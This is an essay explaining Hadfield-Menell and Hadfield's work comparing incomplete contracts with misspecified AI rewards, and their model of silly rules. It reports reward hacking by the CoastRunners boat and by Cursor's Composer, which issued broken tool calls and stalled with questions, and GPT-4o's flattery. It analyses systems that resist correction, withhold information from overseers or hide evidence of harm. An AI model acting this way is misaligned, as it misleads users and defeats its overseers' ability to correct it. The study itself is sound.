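# Incomplete contracts, silly rules and AI alignment: the work of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield

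## Why contracts and reward functions are both incomplete (work up to 2018)

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, wrote two papers that apply the study of contracts and social norms to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In the first, they argue that the goal a designer writes for a machine resembles a contract between people in that it never covers everything, and that human contracts work anyway because law and custom fill in the rest. In the second, written with McKane Andrus, they argue that groups enforce "silly rules", which do nobody any direct good, because these rules help members judge how reliably their group punishes violations. Dress codes are one example. They add that a machine trying to learn human rules may need a model that includes the silly ones.

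The contract argument began as Hadfield's talk *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* at the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop, part of the 2017 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The full text appeared online under the same title in April 2018 (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). The silly-rules paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), followed in November. Both papers were presented in January 2019 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in Honolulu. The proceedings version of the contract paper (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) is condensed, and its introduction omits the two best examples, so the 2018 text is better for detail.

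### The contract that covers everything

Anyone who hires a builder or a shop manager has what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task, and the agent carries it out. The agent has their own interests and usually knows things the principal does not, such as what the job really costs or how hard the agent is working.

In theory, a *complete contingent contract* would solve this problem. This is an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's payment, w(a, s), for every action a in every state of the world s. If the payments are right, an agent who cares only about them will do what the principal would have wanted in every state. A court may enforce the agreement, or traders may do so by ceasing to deal with people who break their word. Economists call an agreement enforced by traders in this way a relational contract.

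Hardly any contract is complete, as the legal scholar Ian Macneil and the economist Oliver Williamson were pointing out in the mid-1970s. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the point with a sale of peas. A farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, and a buyer promises to pay $200. The agreement looks complete because it specifies the quantity, date and price. But if a hurricane destroys the crop, the agreement, read literally, still obliges the farmer to deliver. If the peas arrive on Tuesday but are rotten, the buyer still owes the full $200. Neither party intended either result. The agreement is an *incomplete contract*, one that leaves some actions or circumstances uncovered. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete".

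### The boat that would not finish the race

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a *reward function*, a rule R(s, a) that assigns a number to every action a in every state s. Training pushes the system towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. In principle, the reward function is a complete contingent contract with rewards in place of money. *Reward misspecification* is a difference between the reward function a designer gives an AI and the values of the designer, users and anyone else the system affects.

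The comparison is imperfect because a judge can notice that a contract doesn't mention hurricanes, while a reward function gives a number even to situations the designer forgot. That number is often zero, and training treats it exactly like the numbers the designer chose with care. This is a reason to keep the paper's two terms separate, calling contracts incomplete and rewards misspecified.

The standard example of an incomplete reward function in 2018 came from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a system that OpenAI trained to play the video game CoastRunners. Human players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect progress in the race well enough. The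 trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Ten years on, the same loop is easy to reproduce. A set of miniature test worlds from 2017 includes a boat race on a small grid, with arrow tiles that reward the agent for crossing them in the right direction. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grid into text and trained small language models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the tile rewards. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow. For the two larger sizes, the training reward settled at about 22, while a hidden score for real progress ended near 0. Completing laps would have raised that hidden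 score to about 50. Before training, the same models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap, so the flawed reward produced the gap.

Stating the goal in words only partly closed the gap. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model, which had not been trained on the task, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. A related model, built to reason at length before acting, scored 48 with no description of the goal. Some models can therefore infer what a race track is for from its layout. This is a first step towards what the contract paper says machines need to do, but the paper is concerned with the rules of a community, which are much harder to infer from a layout.

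Commercial systems have the problem too. By March 2026 the software company Cursor was training its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users, with a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways the model exploited its reward. Composer has to issue a "tool call" to read a file or run a command, and the training pipeline threw away every example in which that call was malformed. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. The engineers fixed this by scoring broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits the model made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since code it had not written could not lower its score. This exploit was harder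 to see because asking is often the right thing to do. The rate of editing would have collapsed if the team had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

The discarded tool calls are a very literal example of a gap in a contract, because the agreement fixed no consequence for a whole class of actions. *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, a set of slides from May 2018 (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), had listed the same results for incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards, including "exploitation of gaps".

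### What each author brought

Hadfield-Menell came from engineering, where he had worked with Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan on machines that are uncertain about their own reward. Their "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) treats human and machine as partners who share the human's goal, which the machine does not fully know. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) studies when a machine has an incentive to disable its off switch. A machine that is still estimating its reward has some reason to leave the switch alone, because human input improves the estimate. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017), also written with Smitha Milli, addresses the problem that a designer cannot think of every situation in advance.

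Hadfield had been writing about gaps in contracts since 1990, when she published an article on franchising. In it she tried to connect the economics of long-term business relationships with the legal doctrine of implied terms, the unstated obligations that law or custom adds to a contract. In a 1994 article, she wrote about how competent judges are to interpret incomplete contracts. The contract paper draws on the 1994 article for the idea that parties may leave a term open on purpose because they expect a court with better information to settle it later.

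Gillian Hadfield then worked with the political scientist Barry Weingast on what gives rules their force. In their account, a group classifies some actions as punishable and others as acceptable, but the classification has no effect unless someone enforces it. Their 2012 model has no police or central authority. The group announces its rules and relies entirely on *third-party punishment*, in which members who were not the victims of a violation volunteer to punish it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who build on this model, in effect assume that a victim's own attempt to punish achieves nothing unless a bystander joins in. The announced rules can therefore come to differ from the real ones, because members may not punish violations of every announced rule.

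The shared classification and effective enforcement together make up a *normative social order*. The enforcement can come from courts, or from neighbours who coordinate on whom to criticise and whom to stop hiring. Two people who sign a contract within such an order can both roughly predict how their community would settle a case they never discussed. This is why a hired mover walks around a vase that the contract does not mention.

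### Six reasons, side by side

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that some misspecified rewards are sloppy work and some contracts are badly drafted, but they are more interested in why competent people write incomplete contracts. They go through nine reasons that economists and lawyers have given, condense these to six in a table, and pair each with a counterpart from AI design.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
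|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: the parties cannot think of every contingency | Bounded rationality: the designer misses side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Non-contractibility: no enforcer could verify the term, or no one can describe it clearly | Non-implementability: no known technique can learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
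| The parties expect a third party to complete the contract in a dispute | The designer expects a third party to complete the reward |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding; reward preservation |

Reward functions most closely resemble contracts in failing to cover contingencies that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent, and they kept climbing with later models. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score an answer higher if it contained a goblin or a gremlin. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions, and the habit spread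 from there to answers given without it. Nobody designing the reward would have thought to include a rule about goblins, whereas hurricanes, like the one in the pea farmer example, are a standard worry in farming.

Cost is a separate reason for incompleteness: the designer could have done better but chose not to pay for it. Past a certain point, another hour of a lawyer's or engineer's time costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. The boat race is at least as good an example of this as it is of bounded rationality. CoastRunners already had a score, and a reward for finishing the course would have taken extra work. OpenAI described this as a general habit, writing that because it is often hard to capture exactly what one wants, "we frequently end up using imperfect but easily measured proxies".

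A term is non-contractible when no enforcer could check it at reasonable cost, or when nobody can put it into unambiguous words. A judge can establish that peas were rotten, but not that they were less sweet than the buyer hoped. The contract paper's counterpart is a reward that no known technique can implement. Cursor, for example, wants Composer to write code that helps the person who asked for it. To reward that in a simulated environment, Cursor would need a faithful simulation of the person, and Jackson and colleagues call modelling the user the greatest difficulty in building such environments. Cursor therefore uses the responses of real users, which it can observe. The parallel holds, except that a court's inability to see into the parties' heads is more or less permanent, whereas the limits of known techniques in machine learning can change quickly.

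The next two rows concern people who leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. Parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate, and an AI developer may plan to release a model and then adjust its reward. How much harm a half-specified system can do in the meantime is the question that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise about this practice, and an episode from 2025 gives some idea. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April of that year added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the standard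 evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI launched it. Three days later the company began to roll it back. Iteration worked, in the sense that the bad version was gone within days, but for those days a very large number of people were talking to it. (The word "renegotiation" also flatters the comparison a little. A human agent has to agree to new terms, and nobody asked GPT-4o.)

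The paper's table has a row for completion by a third party but gives no AI example. The closest current practice is perhaps the thumbs-up button, which lets people outside the company supply part of the reward after the fact. But nothing in that arrangement does the job of Hadfield's judges. A court is supposed to be neutral between the parties and to decide by some standard other than its own enjoyment, whereas users were rating answers they had received themselves, and OpenAI found that such feedback can favour the more agreeable reply.

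Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that the parallel in the last row is loose. Economists have described several ways in which strategy keeps contracts incomplete. For example, a party who knows about an unlikely problem may avoid proposing a clause on it because the proposal would reveal the problem and lower the price. These accounts all assume that two parties are bargaining, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that designers and machines do not bargain over a reward function in that way. They offer two substitutes. In "adversarial blinding", the designer deliberately withholds information from the system. Their example is a machine-learning method from 2015 whose classifications carry over better to a new kind of data when the network cannot tell which source its training data came from. This is an existing technique, but only the designer acts strategically. "Reward preservation"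 is closer to the human case: a machine predicts that its designer may rewrite its reward, and withholds information to keep the reward it has. In 2018 they presented this as something that might matter in more advanced systems. Composer's broken tool calls did keep evidence of failure out of its training data, but they benefited the model's reward directly, and nothing in Cursor's account suggests that the model was trying to protect its reward from revision.

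### Designing for a reward that is wrong

From these parallels, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The recent cases are good evidence that it is routine, because two leading developers with strong commercial reasons to get their rewards right still got them wrong in ways that users could see. They are weaker evidence that it is unavoidable, because each developer found the particular flaw and acted on it, although OpenAI removed the goblin-friendly reward too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. The evidence for "unavoidable" comes mostly from contracts, which still have gaps even though commercial lawyers have long tried to close them for clients with a lot of money at stake.

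Because complete contracts were unattainable, economists studied which incomplete contracts work best. The paper proposes that AI researchers likewise assume the reward will differ from what people value, and design both the reward and the system around it with that difference in mind.

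## What contract economics and contract law offer AI design (the 2018 argument)

Economists who study incomplete contracts assume that agents have interests of their own and will use any gap in a contract to serve them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that a machine should, in principle, share its designer's goal, because the designer chooses it. But the machine pursues the reward function as written, and wherever that function departs from what people value, the machine's goal conflicts with theirs. They call a system *weakly strategic* if its reward merely differs from human values. OpenAI's racing boat was weakly strategic because it collected points at the expense of the race but could not stop anyone from retraining it. A *strongly strategic* system can resist correction, for instance by rewriting its reward function, altering its hardware or manipulating the people who oversee it.

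In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not know whether strongly strategic systems would ever exist, and they called this part of their economic analysis speculative. It looks less speculative now. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people, and argues that principal-agent theory is the best way to study them.

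### Five results from economics

If a shop owner cannot put everything a good manager should do into a contract, one solution is to sell the manager the shop. A manager who pays a fixed sum and keeps all the profit has a reason to care about everything that affects it, and in theory this works perfectly if the manager is indifferent to risk and can afford the price. Under a related theory of property rights, from Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), ownership should go to the party whose decisions that cannot be written into a contract matter more to the joint profit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea of "selling the firm to the agent" to AI by proposing to reward the machine for the results of the whole enterprise as well as for its narrow task. A system that tags photographs on a social network might also earn reward for the size of the network and its advertising revenue,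 and lose reward for bad publicity. They suggest that Google probably suffered on all of these measures when its software tagged Black people as gorillas.

The translation would give the photo tagger an owner's rewards without an owner's control, which leaves out half of the economics. For Grossman and Hart, the owner decides what happens when the contract is silent, and ownership encourages investment because it strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining. Withholding control from the tagger is prudent, but it means the proposal rests on the simpler story about the shop, where the seller wanted only profit. A company's profit is only another proxy for what people value, and a system that loses reward for bad publicity can gain by suppressing bad news. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate selling the firm with giving a robot the true human utility function, which designers do not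 know how to write down.

The second idea they borrow is more practical. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied agents who divide their effort between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are not. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so the school may do better to pay a fixed salary.

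In an invented example of this effect, an agent has 10 units of effort and puts m units into a measured task and u units into a poorly measured one. The true value of the work is √m + √u, so each extra unit spent on a task adds less than the one before. The reward is a√m + √u, where a is the strength of the incentive on the measured task. The agent earns the most when one more unit of effort would earn the same on either task, which happens when m = a²u.

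| Incentive a | Effort on m | Effort on u | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | about 4.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | about 3.16 |

Weakening the incentive from 3 to 1 raises the true value, but removing it entirely produces a lower value than either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to self-driving cars. Speed is easy to reward but making room for other drivers is not, so a designer may have to reward speed less than they could.

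The remedy works only if something draws the agent towards u. If the reward has no √u in it, the agent puts all 10 units into m for any a above zero, however small. The racing boat's reward had no such term, so reducing the points would not have made it finish. Holmström and Milgrom get their fixed-salary result by assuming that people do some good work without being paid extra for it. A system that learns only from its reward has no such habits. A language model that has learned from human writing is more like the salaried teacher, and a weaker reward may leave more of its good habits in place.

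The other three results concern strongly strategic systems. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control that comes with knowing enough to decide. An employee who expects a well-informed boss to overrule them has less reason to investigate anything. The boss may therefore do better by staying ignorant, which amounts to a credible promise not to interfere. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine's behaviour may depend on what it believes its overseers know, and that it may have a reason to withhold the information they would need to use an off switch. They ask whether people could have information about a robot's performance that the robot ignores. The advice to stay ignorant transfers badly to AI, though. Aghion and Tirole's boss can reasonably approve proposals unread because the employee's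 interests overlap with the boss's, and that overlap is in doubt with a machine that might resist correction.

Michael Spence (1973) explained how an employer can tell which applicants are more able when all of them would claim to be. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and more able workers 2. A unit of education costs the less able 1 and the more able only ½. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with, say, 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, only the more able will find the education worth getting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a machine's willingness to ask for human input could be a *costly signal*. A misaligned machine loses more by being overruled, because people would choose something further from its objective.

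They acknowledge that a machine could ask often, but only about decisions where it already agrees with people or has little to lose. Cursor's Composer has since done something similar, though without any scheming, by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The paper does not discuss a second problem. Spence's workers all gain the same raise, but a misaligned machine may gain more from people's trust than an aligned one. If trust is worth 3 to the misaligned machine and 1 to the aligned one, with costs as in Spence's example, the misaligned machine will produce up to 3 units of the signal and the aligned one only up to 2. The misaligned machine would then meet any threshold that the aligned one would meet.

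The last result comes from Hart's work on *renegotiation*. When circumstances change and the old contract no longer suits, the parties still bargain from its terms, because either of them can insist on it. Whoever does well under the old terms has to be paid to give them up. A strongly strategic machine might likewise need to be "bought out" of its first reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield advise designers to choose that function with later corrections in mind. They add that a machine that expects a buyout has an incentive to increase what designers must offer it, for example by making itself harder to correct.

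A buyout is also a contract, so something has to enforce it. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) note that most principal-agent models assume enforcement. They doubt that the prospect of future dealings would make an AI too powerful for the police and the army keep its agreements, since it could copy itself or coerce people instead of cooperating with them. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which leaves out catastrophes that nobody foresaw. Carlier and Davidson still think new models could help estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might gain. The existing results are more useful to designers for raising questions than for providing guarantees, and the work on multitasking comes closest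 to giving an answer.

### The robot, the boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard their legal argument as the deeper one. They take its main example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After training, it works in a room where a vase of water stands in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so it has no reason to go around the vase and knocks it over.

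Now suppose someone hires a person on the same terms, at a set amount per box. These *express terms* do not mention vases, but the person walks around the vase anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's *implied terms*, one of which penalizes breaking the vase. The mover might have to pay for the vase, lose the job, get a bad reputation among other employers, be criticized or feel guilty.

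Courts supply some implied terms, and custom supplies others. In a well-known test, English judges ask whether both parties would have replied "Oh, of course" if a bystander had suggested the term while they were making their agreement. (The duty not to smash other people's property mostly comes from negligence law, which applies with or without a contract, but the argument still holds because negligence law is also outside the contract.) The employer can therefore hire a mover without listing everything breakable in the house. The mover can accept, confident that nobody will read in something unreasonable, such as a duty to finish the job after the employer has locked them out.

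*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes another source of unstated obligations that the contract paper does not discuss. The law of agency requires agents to put the principal's interests ahead of their own, because no principal can spell out every wish. This duty of loyalty protects the principal, but the norms in the vase example also protect other people. If the vase belongs to a neighbour and the employer is in a hurry, an agent acting only out of loyalty might break the vase to save time, which those norms would forbid.

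The same question arises for current AI agents, with more at stake. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt asks three questions that the instruction leaves open: whether the agent may use any website it likes, whether its conduct has implicit limits, and when it ought to check with the user.

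Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a general rule, such as a penalty for disturbing its surroundings, would not fix the robot, because breaking the vase may sometimes be right. In one of their cases, the mover cannot meet the contract's deadline without knocking the vase over. In another, the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, and nobody cares about the vase. They then change the second case so that the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make recovery less likely. The physical movements are the same each time, so a rule about vases or disturbance would not account for the difference. A competent mover can often tell the cases apart by working out what the community would punish and, when that is too hard, can ask a lawyer or, in the end, a court.

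### Norms from outside the reward

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture from this example that any robust solution to alignment will need "normative resources external to the reward structure". They want machines that can read a community's norms, whatever those are, predict its reactions, and give negative weight to actions it would punish. They don't propose installing a fixed list of the community's values, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

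At a September 2020 seminar, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield gave an example of why a list of rules would fail. The written rule is that a red light means stop. But someone who watches drivers go through red lights in the middle of the night, when there is no traffic, may conclude that the community accepts this. A machine that knew only the written rule would get the norm wrong.

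*Law Informs Code* (2022) develops the legal side of the idea. It agrees that no contract between a person and a machine can be complete, because training never covers every situation. It proposes that AI learn from how people write, interpret and enforce contracts. The machine would use contracts as a guide to people's obligations without having to be a party to one, which mostly avoids the question of whether a machine can intend to make a promise.

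The conjecture is that outside norms are necessary, not that they are sufficient. It rests on an analogy with people, and a single example about a vase cannot rule out other methods. This support is too weak for the paper's conclusion that alignment will "inevitably" require machines to take account of what communities condemn.

### Objections to the analogy

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, examine the analogy between contracts and AI design using standard criteria, one of which is that each difference between the two sides weakens the argument. They judge the analogy strong. Several differences matter, however, and they say they have not listed any.

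The most obvious problem is that punishment does not hurt a machine. A human mover can lose money, work and friends, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". Kolt doubts that conventional enforcement will work on AI agents, and warns that giving them human-like interests so that penalties work could backfire. Jerry Kaplan was more hopeful, arguing in *Fortune* (2015) that one can punish a machine by interfering with its goals. Fines deter corporations, which have no feelings either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests penalties such as restricting an agent's access to networks or making it pay for its computing, but notes that a punished agent could copy itself and carry on under new credentials. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law can give AI agents incentives only if we can first tell them apart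 and attribute actions to agents with stable goals.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer the objection by building the penalty into the machine. People internalise punishment as guilt and shame, and Adam Smith described this in 1759 as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". Even very young children spontaneously object when someone breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have only just learned. A designer could build a counterpart by making the machine assign a loss to any action it predicts a community would judge wrongful.

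The paper gives no formula, but the simplest version would be

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − c·p(s, a),

where R is the original reward, p is the predicted probability that the community would judge action a wrongful in state s, and c is the weight on that judgement. Suppose the detour around the vase costs the robot 1 unit of reward, and c is 10. In an ordinary living room p might be 0.9, so breaking the vase carries a penalty of 9, and the robot takes the detour. With trauma patients waiting, p might fall to 0.05 and the penalty to 0.5, and the robot goes straight through. This is what the paper hopes for, and the same p would cover rugs and cats without anyone having to list them. But someone still has to choose c. If it were 1, the robot would break the vase in the living room as well. The machine also has to learn p from data, so the outside norms reach it through another part of the reward that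 can be wrong.

Predicting disapproval is also different from caring about what people disapprove of. If the robot learns p from the criticism it receives, p will partly measure its chance of getting caught. Suppose that hiding the pieces lowers the robot's reward by 0.2 and cuts p to 0.01. Breaking the vase and hiding the evidence then lowers its expected reward by 0.3, compared with 1 for the detour. The paper's wording seems to avoid this problem, because how people *would* judge the action does not depend on whether they find out. But the paper does not explain how to train a machine to predict that judgment when people can only react to what they see. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows what can go wrong when approval is part of the reward. Smith distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it, and a machine designed only to win praise would have a reason to hide the pieces.

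LaCroix and Bengio also worry about explicit rules, because a system that maximises something under constraints often ends up at the limit of what the constraints allow, as companies do when they stay just within the law. They expect broad principles that people interpret to be harder to exploit than precise rules. This favours implied terms over a longer list of express ones, though a judge can apply a principle only to conduct that is discovered.

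Designers must also decide whose norms the machine should read. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone in the United States who sheltered a person escaping from slavery risked a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison. In many northern towns, the neighbours would have condemned anyone who helped the slave-catchers. A robot that predicted punishment accurately would have found two opposed sets of norms, and the federal courts enforced the monstrous one.

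Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield address disagreement about values. They cite the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen for the point that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own good, and conclude that any collective choice will be misaligned with somebody's values. They do not discuss unjust norms, and their requirement that a machine read a norm "whatever its content" makes the omission more serious. The penalty is only one term in the reward, so something else could outweigh it, but that would have to come from the designer's own reward function, which the argument assumes is incomplete. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements. A machine would need something of this kind to decide which of a community's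 norms it should obey.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that norms are not just an indirect form of preferences, so a machine would need to learn more than what people want. They cut this passage from the 2019 version. Preferences belong to individuals, they argue, while a norm is a stable pattern that emerges when many individuals interact. Often the preference follows from the norm. The mover, for example, prefers the longer route because of how others would react to a broken vase. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the paper among critiques of treating alignment as a matter of matching preferences.

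Driving conventions support Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view that norms do not reduce to preferences alone. Suppose every driver wants only to be on the same side of the road as everyone else. Driving on the left and driving on the right are then both stable, so two countries could have drivers with identical preferences and opposite norms. A machine given only those preferences would also need information about what drivers expect of one another to determine which side to use. Norms might still reduce to preferences and expectations together, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that a good theory of norms will build on individuals' perceptions, valuations and actions.

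The vase example shows the importance of norms less clearly. If the vase belongs to the person who hired the robot, a robot that had learned only that person's wishes would also walk around it. Norms matter more when the vase belongs to a neighbour and the person who hired the robot does not care what happens to it.

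## How silly rules help a group judge whether its rules are enforced (the 2019 model)

A machine that learns a community's norms by watching people will come across many that seem to benefit no one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce this problem by asking what an AI system would learn from studying how the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, make arrows.

Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each arrow is 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, to suit its owner's height, and has only dark feathers. The men smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke. Smoking may make the shaft harder and straighter, but it seems to do nothing for the feathers, and a cold arrow works too. The men also make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their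 game with a shotgun.

An AI that worked out which steps make an arrow fly, and copied only those, would produce good arrows but break the group's rules. One Awá man breaks these rules by making arrows that are 2.3 metres long and have bright feathers. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and only women use them, to make ritual headbands and bracelets for the men. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not mix with the other villagers.

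Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the mockery as evidence that the arrow-making customs are rules that the group enforces. The ethnographers Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal read the customs somewhat differently. In *Ontology of the self and material culture* (2010), they conclude from fieldwork between 2005 and 2009 that neither function nor symbolism alone explains the arrows, and that making them is part of what it is to be an Awá man. They call the strange arrows "another sign" of this man's loss of "Awá-ness", so he may have drifted away from the village before he began making arrows differently, though one case can't show which came first.

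### Important rules and silly rules

An *important rule* is one that directly benefits someone else when a person follows it. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit lowers other people's risk of an accident. A *silly rule* is one that gives no one else a direct material benefit when a person follows it. Someone who goes bareheaded where custom requires a head covering may offend people and be punished for it, but does them no material harm. "Silly" refers only to this missing benefit, and the rule can still mean a great deal to the group, as the feathers do to the Awá.

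Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a rule that does nothing by itself can support a group's other rules by improving *legibility*, meaning how easily an observer can tell which rules the group enforces and how reliably. Social scientists mostly explain each norm separately, by what it does for cooperation or coordination. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to leave tools outside overnight and wants to know whether the neighbours would act against a thief. Thefts are rare, so the farmer has little evidence. But people break the dress code every week, and the farmer can watch how the neighbours react.

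### How the model works

The model describes a group with a fixed set of rules that every member knows and, as in Hadfield and Weingast's account, no police. Each interaction involves two randomly chosen members, one randomly assigned to be the victim and the other the bystander, and a *scofflaw*, an outsider who breaks the rule in question whenever they can get away with it. A share θ of the members are punishers, who always punish a violation when they are the bystander, and the rest never do.

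Before chance assigns the roles, every punisher pays a small cost, c, to signal that they will punish. Everyone sees the signals, so each meeting shows a member whether the other one is a punisher. The scofflaw then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim receives +1 if the scofflaw obeys and −1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim receives 0 either way. Bystanders gain nothing in any case, and a punisher is out of pocket by c. (The printed formula for the bystander has the opposite sign, which would pay punishers for signalling, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left it that way in the published version. Their description in words is clearly what they meant.)

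Members know everything except θ. A victim's expected payoff under an important rule is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. For members who pay c, the share must be slightly higher. Before each interaction, a member can leave and receive 0 from then on. Leaving is permanent because a person who has left learns nothing new about the group and so has no reason to return.

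Each member's belief about θ is a Beta distribution with two running counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers. The estimate of θ is α/(α + β). The starting counts represent past experience and need not be whole numbers. A member who starts at 30:20 estimates θ at 0.60, and meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 0.59. A member who starts at 1.2:0.8 also estimates 0.60, but meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 0.40. This second member may leave a sound group after one unlucky meeting and never learn that leaving was a mistake.

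*Density*, d, is the share of interactions that silly rules govern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want to compare groups that differ only in density, so in their model silly interactions come on top of the important ones and do not replace them. This requires an adjustment to the discount factor γ, the weight a member gives to a reward one interaction later. If silly interactions simply filled the gaps between important ones, the important ones would come later in the sequence and count for less. The correction is

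γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.9, γ_d is 0.99. Ten steps at 0.99 shrink a reward about as much as one step at 0.9, which is appropriate for a group that has ten interactions in the time another group has one. By their Proposition 1, this correction makes the expected discounted total from important interactions the same at every density. In the example, a group with no silly rules has a total weight of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Only a tenth of the dense group's interactions are important, so its total is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

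### When watching is free

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that, when signalling costs nothing, the *value of perfect information* falls to zero as d approaches 1. This value is how much better a member would do, on average, if told θ at the outset.

The proof uses a simple strategy in which the member stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions, observes them, and then decides permanently whether to leave. At d = 0.99 this means 10 observations, of which only 0.1 are expected to be important. At d = 0.9999 it means 100 observations, with 0.01 expected to be important. As d rises, the member sees more of the group while risking less, and in the limit learns θ exactly at no expected loss. The best possible strategy does at least as well, so in the limit the member would gain nothing from being told θ.

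The proof depends heavily on c being zero. Otherwise, the same period of watching reduces a punisher's payoff by c/√(1 − d), which grows without limit as d approaches 1. Members of a group with almost nothing but silly rules would therefore be very well informed, but its punishers would lose too much to stay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to find out what happens between these extremes.

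### What happened in the simulations

They simulated 1,000 groups for each setting, each starting with 100 members. They measured time in *timesteps* of 1/(1 − d) interactions, so a member can expect one important interaction per timestep at any density. A group counted as surviving if it had at least two members left.

| Starting belief | True θ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30:20 (settled) | 0.6 | Denser groups shrink and collapse more often, especially when c is high |
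| 1.2:0.8 (shaken) | 0.6 | With low c, about 75% of groups at d = 0.9 survive 250 timesteps, with about 50 members on average; less dense groups that survive lose most of their members |
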